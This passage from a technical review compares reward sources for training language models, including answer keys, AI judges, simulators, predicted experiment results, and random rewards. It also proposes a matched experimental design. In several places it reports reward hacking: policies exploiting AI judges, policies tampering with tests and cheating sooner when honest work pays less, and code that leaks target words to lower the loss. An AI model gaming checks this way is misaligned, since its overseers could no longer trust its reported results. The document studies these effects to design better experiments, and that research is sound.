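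On 270 further problems, agents with real residuals reached the target and stayed there in 75.8% of cases. The rates for the four comparison strategies (meaningless channels, a fixed sequence of operations, random choice, and choice by the score alone) ranged from 33.9% to 60.1%. Agents with real residuals also used less of their budget than agents with meaningless channels in all three tasks, under both familiar and altered conditions. The format of the feedback therefore can't explain the whole advantage. Meaningless numbers might mislead an agent that trusts them and so exaggerate the advantage, but agents that chose by the score alone also did worse than those with real residuals.

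This control concerns success and budget, and was not part of the comparison in the table above. Another control concerns false progress, meaning score increases without physical improvement. When the researchers combined all the residual violations into one extra number, the rate of false progress fell from 39.5% to 11.6%. With separate residuals it fell to 2.3%, so the combined number achieved about three quarters of that reduction.

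The language model contributed little to the savings. A fixed rule that received the same residuals and ranked the operations in a preset way used only 0.9% more of the full budget.

### From the simulator to the instrument

The agents made all these decisions in digital twins, which are simulators of particular equipment, so the withheld reference was simulated too. The researchers then froze selected protocols and ran them on three real instruments, without returning any measurements to the agents.

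The structured-light protocol transferred well to hardware. In the main configuration, it needed on average 60.0% of the projection budget to reach the target, compared with 95.8% for a standard sequence of patterns. A separate laser scanner supplied the reference heights. The new protocol also did better in two other configurations. In beam shaping, the target width of each spot was 0.50 on the apparatus's optical scale. The width was 0.59 in simulation and 0.67 on the instrument, so the real error was almost twice the simulated one. In interferometry, the hardware test used a different evaluation score from the simulation. It compared intensity patterns because the detector records intensity, not phase.

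The rates of 23.6% to 39.0% therefore describe agents in simulated optics, and nobody measured the same rates on the instruments. The agents' parameters were also fixed, so they tried to raise the score within a single experiment, without any training. A policy trained on residuals would have many more chances to find decisions that satisfy every residual and still fail physically, and only the withheld reference would reveal them.

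### Laboratory feedback

Other systems learn from physical readings without changing a model's parameters. *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a robot arm, a balance and a pH meter to prepare solutions. After each trial, a language model interpreted the readings and wrote lessons into a memory, for example that a starting pH of 7.74 calls for about 8 grams of acid before the next measurement. The system completed pH tasks in 48.2% less time, and its safety checks blocked 60.0% fewer actions.

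A language model may pick promising genes or proteins from what it already knows, without using laboratory results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested whether models use such results in CRISPR screens, in which biologists disable many genes to find those that affect a trait. Every language model tested performed better with the results of earlier rounds than without them, so the models did use them. A policy trained specifically to respond to such feedback did better still.

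Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, found less benefit. They replayed 36 sets of recorded protein measurements, so the data were real, but a language model could choose only from measurements that had already been made. The model could revise a predictor of protein properties and choose 96 more measurements in each of six rounds. Giving it full control did not work detectably better than making random edits to the predictor (a difference of −0.008 in transformed rank correlation, 95% interval −0.034 to 0.018). Repeated feedback also did not detectably improve on a single recommendation at the start. The model's edits did help in a narrower comparison against making no edits.

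### Research ideas before and after the experiment

The outcome of a research idea is the result of carrying it out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours carrying out an idea written by a human expert or a language model. Reviewers had already rated the written ideas from 1 to 10, and new reviewers rated the finished projects on the same scale without knowing where the ideas came from.

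| | Written idea | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

If the ratings given before execution had served as a reward, training would have favoured the AI ideas. The human ideas scored higher after execution. Their lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' ratings is.

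The second set of ratings is also a judgement, though one based on experimental results. Reviewers of finished projects paid more attention to missing baselines and weak experimental design, so some of the drop reflects a stricter standard. But that standard applied to both groups, and the effectiveness ratings of human ideas barely changed.

Researchers can also check ideas against later publications, which takes fewer resources than running experiments. *HindSight* (2026) compared an AI judge's ratings of generated ideas with how well the ideas matched later research. Ideas that the judge rated as more novel tended to match less well (correlation −0.29). Matching is an imperfect measure of an idea's quality, however, because an idea that doesn't work can still anticipate a popular topic, and a truly original idea may match nothing.

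### Rewards from completed experiments

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, trained a policy to propose ways to improve the training of a small language model. Another model wrote the code for each idea, and the code ran for a fixed time. The reward was 1 divided by the small model's final loss (its prediction error), or 0 if the code failed to run.

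The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each batch showed no clear upward trend. By the end, 119 of 128 ideas in a batch were versions of the same two simple changes, up from 51 at the start.

Failed code received a reward of zero, which may explain most of this. The unmodified program had a loss of 3.255, or a reward of 0.307. If every idea that ran had only matched that loss, an increase in the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would produce the whole rise in average reward. The policy could therefore have learned to propose ideas that are easy to code without learning to propose better ones.

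The measured results depend partly on which model writes the code. On a second task, 84% of one model's ideas ran successfully when that model coded them itself, but only 42% of the same ideas did when GPT-5 wrote the code. The loss measurement also had to be fixed during development, because some ideas let the small model see the words it was supposed to predict, which lowers the loss without improving the model. The researchers then changed the evaluation to reveal one word at a time.

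### Rewards from predicted experiments

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate that testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical training run would cost over $16 million. Instead, they rewarded each proposal based on how much gain a frozen language model forecast for it, given the records of 100 real experiments in its prompt. Three times during training, they ran some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals and added the results to the prompt, for 200 real experiments in all.

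To measure how well prediction and execution agreed, the researchers ran four proposals for each of 60 test cases. For this analysis, they extended training to 128 steps and added a fourth update. The table compares this method with a version whose records never changed. The last column shows the cosine between advantages calculated from predicted gains and those calculated from real gains.

| Predictor | Pairs of proposals ranked correctly | Agreement of advantages |
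|---|---|---|
| Fixed records, step 16 | 72% | 0.69 |
| Fixed records, step 128 | 37% | −0.42 |
| Updated records, throughout | 61% to 69% | 0.50 to 0.71 |

With fixed records, a predictor that started well ended up less accurate than chance. Part of the difference could come from the two policies writing different proposals, so the researchers also scored identical proposals with both sets of records. At step 96, the predictor ranked 46% of pairs correctly with the original records and 61% with the updated ones.

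One wrong prediction accounts for part of the decline. The predictor estimated that a change to the optimiser settings of the NanoChat model family would score between +0.7 and +1.25 on the reward scale, but it actually scored about −1.46. In the run with fixed records, the change's share of NanoChat proposals rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In the other run, the change was tested seven times during the first update and did harm five times, and its share fell to 8%.

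Real results can also mislead a predictor. In a variant that ran randomly chosen proposals, one change happened to improve the model it was tried on by 1.43%, and the predictor began to reward it. In the final test, that change made up over half of the policy's proposals for that model family and made models worse on average. The variant's average real gain was 10.84 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 17.06 when the researchers ran the highest-rated proposals.

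Lin and colleagues didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning on executed results alone, so their experiment can't show how much using predicted results instead lowers performance. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, made that comparison with agents that enter machine-learning competitions. They scored the agents by average percentile on the competitions' leaderboards.

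| Reward in training | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters | GPU-hours, larger agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 7.3 | 9.6 | – |
| Executed results | 15.2 | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predicted results | 12.9 | 16.1 | 330 |
| Predicted, with about 10% executed | 13.5 | 16.8 | – |
| The same mixture, with corrections | 16.4 | 21.6 | 349 |

Prediction alone achieved about 71% of the improvement from execution at both sizes. One correction uses results from the executed tenth to fit a rising curve that converts predicted scores into real ones, and the other gives those results more weight when predictions are noisy.

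The theory behind the method splits each prediction into the true score, a bias and random noise. It shows that bias can limit the final result however long training lasts, and that the corrections remove this limit. But it assumes that the bias only stretches or compresses the scale of scores. A rising curve keeps predictions in the same order, so it can't correct a predictor that ranks bad proposals above good ones, as Lin and colleagues' fixed predictor eventually did. The theory also doesn't explain why the corrected mixture beat full execution. Predictions may have distinguished between failed programs that all earn the same score when run. Or the difference may be due to chance, since repeated attempts by one trained agent don't show how much separate training runs vary.

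A predictor that forecasts past experiments well may still be unreliable as a training reward. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on 2,653 experiments. Supplying earlier results from the same setting raised the forecasts' average rank correlation with measured gains from 0.506 to 0.774. Such forecasts are useful for choosing which experiments to run, but the test did not include a policy being trained against the predictor, which could learn to exploit its errors. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that predictors trained only on successful runs are least accurate on programs with bugs, which an untrained policy often writes.

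### Labels for simulators, predictors and instruments

The word "real" is a poor label for a condition. Yang and colleagues also trained a robot policy, and their "real environment" for it was a simulated robot arm. Success in the simulator raised the policy's success rate from 37.4% to 38.3%, a vision model's estimates of progress raised it to 39.2%, and the two together raised it to 41.2%. Those results compare a simulator with a predictor, and no physical robot took part. More specific labels would prevent this confusion:

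| Label | Source of the reward | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Live instrument | A reading taken after the policy acts | Sensor, calibration, processing, error on repeated measurements |
| Recorded measurement | A reading from an earlier experiment | Which options had readings, and whether the policy could have seen them before |
| Simulator | A program that imitates the equipment | Its errors against the equipment, in the range the policy explores |
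| Completed computer experiment | A program that someone has run | Who wrote the code, how failures count, the scale of the run |
| Predictor | A model's estimate, without a run | Agreement with execution on the policy's own outputs, at several stages of training |
| Review of results | A person's or model's rating of a finished experiment | What the reviewer saw, and the standard applied |

A predictor is a proxy even if its prompt contains only real results. A simulator is also a proxy if the goal concerns the equipment it imitates. A completed computer experiment is an outcome for the system it ran on, but a 25-minute run on a small model is a proxy if the developers want methods that work on much larger models.

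Many experiments need more than one label. *OPERA*, for example, needs one for its simulated decisions and another for its hardware tests. A description of mixed rewards also needs to include the proportion from each source. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) recommends using predictions to select candidates, and executing uncertain cases or sending them to a person. Under that rule, the share of results that come from execution depends on the predictor's confidence, so it can change during training and differ between conditions.

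## Matching the conditions on noise, sparsity and density

Two correctly labelled conditions can still differ in how often they update the policy and how often they reward a mistake. An experimenter can estimate both frequencies before training from the policy's success rate and the verifier's error rates.

In the earlier example, a policy solves each problem 5% of the time and writes eight answers per problem. With an error-free answer key, 34% of the groups of eight contain a right answer and so update the policy. A second condition uses an AI judge that also scores each answer 0 or 1, but accepts 80% of right answers and 21.8% of wrong ones. One of Wang's 7-billion-parameter judges had these rates at the start of training.

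The judge accepts 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.218 = 24.7% of all answers, so the share of groups that update the policy is

1 − 0.753⁸ = 0.90

The judge updates the policy far more often, but mostly by rewarding wrong answers. In 64% of the groups that lead to an update, there is no right answer to reward. The gap closes as the problems get easier:

| Policy's success rate | Groups that update it, answer key | Groups that update it, judge | Share of the judge's rewards that go to wrong answers |
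|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 90% | 84% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% | 52% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 21% |

### Planting the judge's errors in the key's rewards

The judge's J is 0.80 − 0.218 = 0.58. An experimenter can give the answer key the same J by flipping some of its rewards at random. Flipping a share e reduces the answer key's J to 1 − 2e, so flipping 21% of the rewards matches the judge's J.

Flipping 21% of the key's rewards also brings the share of groups that update the policy to 89%, but this matches the judge only because the judge's two error rates are almost equal. A stricter judge that accepted 60% of right answers and 1.8% of wrong ones would have the same J but would update the policy in only 32% of groups, while the flipped key would still do so in 89%. It is safer to impose the two error rates separately, by withholding the reward from 20% of right answers and granting it to 21.8%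 of wrong ones. The conditions then start with the same J, the same acceptance rate and the same overall spread of rewards.

The match may not last. In Wang's runs with the larger policy, the share of wrong answers this judge accepted rose to 54% late in training. If it still accepted 80% of right answers, J had fallen to 0.26, while the planted errors would have kept J at 0.58 in the key condition. The experimenter could instead use what psychologists call a yoked control, running the judge condition first, recording both error rates every few steps, and planting errors at those changing rates in the key condition.

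Even then, only the rates match. Random errors leave the average update pointing in the right direction, whereas a judge's errors can misdirect it. A judge's mistakes may also cluster by problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among a rule-based checker's failures within groups of eight answers, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. If a judge accepts all eight wrong answers to one problem and none to the next, the policy updates less often than the calculation above suggests.

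The experimenter wants to study these remaining differences. If the judge still does worse than a key with the same error rates, the kind of error is the likely cause. *OPERA* applied the same idea to feedback by using meaningless channels.

### How far apart the rewards are

When rewards are graded, how far apart they are also matters. Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance, the average squared distance between the rewards of the policy's outputs and their mean. If a share a of the outputs gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the variance is a × (1 − a), which is 0.048 for the answer key in the example and 0.186 for the judge. Their theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward to rise by a set amount. This minimum scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so it doubles when the variance falls to an eighth.

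To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several rewards on the same scale. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a trusted reward model stood in for the true reward and labelled the comparisons for the others. Four of the rewards show the range:

| Reward in training | Reward variance | Pairs of the policy's own outputs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
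| Reward model trained on other outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with its scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

As the theory predicts, the policy improved much more slowly with the squeezed reward than with less accurate reward models. Some proxies outperformed the true reward in the first couple of passes through the data, but their gains levelled off sooner with longer training. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These correlations are based on only a handful of rewards, and the "true" reward was itself a learned judgement. The experiment still shows that which reward works best can depend on how long training lasts.

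A reward can be too sparse for a model to learn from. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing an exact film quotation. A model that produced it about 3.5% of the time before training learned the task after about 40 steps without progress, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. The researchers also built a dense reward from the number of edits separating the output from the quotation, and concluded that a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before. A program computes both rewards from the same fixed text, so the source of the reward cannot explain their different effects.

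The effects of sparsity can also be mistaken for a weakness of outcome-grounded rewards. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) found that policies able to tamper with their tests started cheating sooner when honest solutions earned less reward.

### Ways to close a density gap

The simplest remedy is to turn the judge's graded score into 0 or 1 with a threshold. This stops training from favouring the more plausible of two accepted answers, but it does not make the judge's rewards as sparse as an answer key's. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested one reward model at four thresholds, using 750 responses to maths problems whose answers are hard to check. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures. The final column is for a policy that solves 5% of problems and writes eight answers to each.

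| Threshold | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Groups that would update the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 | 99% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 | 97% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.50 | 91% |
| 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 | 84% |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 7 halves the false positives but rejects many more right answers, and density stays far above the key's 34%. Because the threshold sets the judge's error rates, the experimenter should choose it before seeing any results.

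The outcome-grounded reward can also be made denser. In coding, it can be the share of tests passed. In Li, Liu and colleagues' comparison, which kept the source of the reward the same, this denser reward led early but finished about level. However, partial credit changes the objective, because a program that passes nine of ten tests scores 0.9 even though it may be useless. Partial credit also can't help if every program in the group crashes. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the judge should estimate that share instead of giving an overall rating, so that the comparison stays fair.

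Using larger groups does not change the objective. In the example, training with the answer key would require about 45 answers per problem, instead of eight, to update the policy as often as training with the judge, which means generating more than five times as much text.

Tao and colleagues combine a rule-based checker with a reward model. The checker accepts or rejects each response in a group. The reward model's scores then rank the responses within each set, with rewards in a narrow range around 1 for accepted responses and around 0 for rejected ones. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with both scored 66.3 on problems that are hard to check, compared with 57.1 for the checker alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone.

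The hybrid is hard to classify, however, as a condition in a comparison of sources. If the checker rejects every answer in a group, only the reward model distinguishes between them, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales up the small differences in their scores. For a policy that solves 5% of problems, this would happen in at least 66% of groups, so most of the training would depend on the reward model alone. The improvement over the checker may also come partly from giving credit to right answers that the checker rejects. In their test of verifiers, Tao and colleagues found that the library they used as the checker accepted only 38.6% of the right answers.

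Filtering the problems by difficulty avoids these complications. On problems that the policy solves half the time, rewards from the key and from the judge each update the policy in 99% of groups. The experimenter should choose the problems once, by gold success rate, and use the same list in both conditions. Filtering each condition by its own rewards would leave the policies training on different problems. The drawback of filtering is that the result applies only to problems of medium difficulty, whereas Lyu and colleagues saw policies exploit judges only on hard ones.

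More updates do not guarantee more learning either. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a filter that predicts the policy's success rate on 24 problems and picks mainly those nearest one half for training. At their usual learning rate, the filter raised the share of groups with mixed results by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some settings, and not in those where the share rose most. The accuracy gains mostly appeared where the policy was likely to fail more often than it succeeded, so the filter steered training towards easier problems.

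### What to hold equal

Dense rewards can take a lot of computation, and whether they seem worthwhile depends on how the experimenter measures it. Singh and colleagues tested a dense reward that involves no judgement. They cut each solution at five points, had the policy write four continuations from each cut, and checked the final answers against the answer key. The share of right answers estimates the chance of solving the problem from that point, so each stretch of the solution earns credit for raising that share. The table compares a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained this way with one rewarded only for final answers.

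| Held equal | Lead of the dense reward (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 |
| Training time on the same hardware | −7.8 |
| Amount of text generated | −14.3 |

The continuations took up 91% of the generated text. With the same amount of text, the policy rewarded for final answers made 584 updates and the other policy made 50. The difference in time was smaller because the computer generates continuations in large batches and never trains on them. All three comparisons are correct but measure different things, so an experimenter could make either reward look better by choosing which one to report. AI judges raise the same issue because they need computing time for every output they score.

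Researchers can also compare policies at an equal distance from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. Otherwise, a policy may look more exploited only because it has moved further. In Wang's runs, two policy–judge pairs ranked in the same order by steps and by KL divergence. One pair took 2.6 times as many steps as the other, and 2.3 times as much KL divergence, before the policy fooled the judge to a set degree.

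The choice of where to compare policies still favours some rewards over others. Razin and colleagues found that accurate rewards typically reach a given level of true reward with less KL divergence from the starting model. Comparing at equal distance, measured this way, therefore favours accurate rewards, while comparing early in training at equal steps favours rewards with higher variance. Comparing at equal distance can also hide the harm a reward does later in training. When Singh and colleagues gave a dense reward too much weight in a separate experiment, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, and the policy ended about 30 times as far from the starting model as with a low weight. Comparing the two policies at the smaller distance would have meant stopping the high-weight run early, which could have missed much of the fall.

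 The practical answer is to record updates, computing time and KL divergence throughout every run, and to name the main comparison before training starts.

The learning rate also needs to be tuned separately for each condition. Singh and colleagues' filter raised one small model's accuracy by 1.7 points with the amount of generated text held equal. In another study of the same model, doubling the learning rate without the filter raised accuracy by 1.9 points. An experimenter who tunes the learning rate for one condition and reuses it in the other could easily mistake a gain from the learning rate for an effect of the reward.

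### When matching removes the effect

Matching can go too far. If judges do harm because they accept wrong answers, adding the same false positives to the answer key's rewards removes the advantage the experiment was meant to measure. It would be the same mistake to compare deaths in cars with and without seat belts only among crashes with equally bad injuries.

This objection is stronger for errors than for density. Developers use an answer key largely because they hope it will produce few false positives. Density depends heavily on problem difficulty and the number of answers per problem, which developers can change without changing the source of the reward. But errors and density aren't fully separate, since the judge's reward in the example is dense mainly because of its false positives.

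Reporting matched and unmatched comparisons side by side answers most of the objection. Suppose policies trained on the key solve 60% of new problems, policies trained on the key with random errors planted at the judge's rates solve 57%, and policies trained on the judge solve 50%. A developer who switched from the key to this judge would lose 10 points, which is the unmatched difference. About 3 of those points come from the random errors and the change in density they cause. The other 7 come from whatever the planted errors didn't reproduce, such as mistakes the policy can learn to trigger. If the policies trained with planted errors had also solved only 50%, the error rates alone could explain the loss, and a more accurate judge might remove it.

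### Rewards that carry no information

A comparison also needs a baseline that shows how much a policy improves when its reward carries no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards from the answer key. The first version of the paper also reports gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 from a format reward for putting the answer in a box.

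In that experiment, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. A judge that raised accuracy by 25 points would have looked almost as good as the answer key, but so would nearly any other reward. Random rewards helped much less or not at all in other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

Researchers disagree about why training on random rewards can improve a model. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96, but one with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. They argue that this strengthens habits the model already has. One such habit, reasoning by writing code without running it, rose from 65% of answers to over 90%. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*,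 calculate that the bias from clipping is too small for a model to learn anything from it alone, though clipping does make the model more certain of its answers. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and suggest that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains from spurious rewards to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the wording exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious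 Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower with the official chat format than without it, and that much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to its score without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found similar discrepancies between the starting scores in several papers, including Shao and colleagues', and official or standardised results.

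*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo 2, saved at slightly different points in its original training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. With another set, the later version gained 4.5 points on average, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80%. Results vary so much that a single run of a random-reward baseline is unreliable.

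The prompts matter too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Clay and colleagues argue that random rewards can help when all the prompts come from a narrow subject the model already knows, but can do damage when the prompts are varied.

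Even without settling this dispute, an experimenter could expose most of the effects described here by using a random baseline, a format baseline, problems newer than the model and a second model family. The random baseline should also match the density of the condition it is compared with. Rewarding half of all outputs at random updates the policy in 99% of groups of eight, far more often than an answer key does on hard problems. Shuffling the condition's own rewards within each group keeps every group's mean and spread while removing any link between reward and correctness.

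### A worked design

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a policy trained on an answer key shows weaker Goodhart effects than one trained on an AI judge. The experimenter uses newly generated word problems whose answers a program has computed. Before training, the policy attempts each problem 64 times, and the experimenter sets aside medium problems, which it solves 20% to 80% of the time, and hard ones, which it solves 2% to 10% of the time. On the medium problems, the two conditions have similar density, so differences between them mostly reflect errors in the reward. The hard problems show what happens when density differs as well.

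Every condition uses the same problems, group size and required answer format:

| Condition | Reward | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1 for a right answer, 0 otherwise | – |
| Key with fixed errors | The key's reward, with the judge's starting error rates planted at random | Random errors, and the density they add |
| Key with changing errors | The same, with rates that follow the judge's through training | Growth in the error rates |
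| Judge, 0 or 1 | The judge's score, cut at a threshold fixed in advance | Errors tied to features of the answer or problem |
| Judge, graded | The judge's full score | Grading, and the density it adds |
| Shuffled baseline | The 0-or-1 judge's rewards, shuffled within each group | Not applicable: a baseline |
| Format baseline | 1 for the required format, 0 otherwise | Not applicable: a baseline |

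The comparison between the answer key and the graded judge is the unmatched one. The run with the 0-or-1 judge has to come before the run with the answer key and changing errors, because the second run uses the judge's error rates from the first.

Eight runs per condition, on two lists of problems and with two model families, make 224 runs, which is feasible with small models. Singh and colleagues completed 1,668 runs in 1,468 hours of processor time, although running a judge would require more computation. If scores within a condition have a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two condition means has a standard error of one point, and the experiment can reliably detect effects of about three points. Using fewer runs is risky. Singh and colleagues saw a gain over six runs that did not reappear in eighteen new ones.

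For the final evaluation, each policy answers 2,000 new problems. A separately written program grades the answers, and people check a sample that includes every kind of answer on which this program and the training checker disagree. The experimenter tests each policy both by sampling answers and by always taking the most probable token, as Wang did. The training checker should accept only answers in the required format. When Singh and colleagues used a more lenient checker, some policies gradually stopped boxing their answers, which can distort a comparison in either direction.

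Accuracy alone would not reveal a Goodhart effect, so the experimenter also plots the training reward against the gold reward throughout each run.

Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol covers most of what readers would need to interpret the results:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its identity, version and settings, how it extracts answers, how many outputs it can process, and which grader the evaluation used |
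| Verifier errors | False positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, the structure of the errors, attempts to fool any model-based verifier, and the share of invalid verdicts |
| Training | The gold reward beside the training reward, the final and best checkpoints, success with one attempt and with several, and the variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family, random and format baselines, problems newer than the models, a test for contamination, and results by problem and category |
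| Data | An audit of the answer key, fine-tuning data filtered by gold reward, and the released verdicts and code |

A comparison of reward sources should also report the share of groups that updated the policy, the planted error rates at each stage, the amount of text generated, the computing time, the KL divergence, and the learning rates tried in each condition. The experimenter should publish the plan, including the main comparison and budget, before the first run. If the released data include the training reward and gold reward of every output, other researchers can recalculate J and density at any step and check whether the conditions matched.
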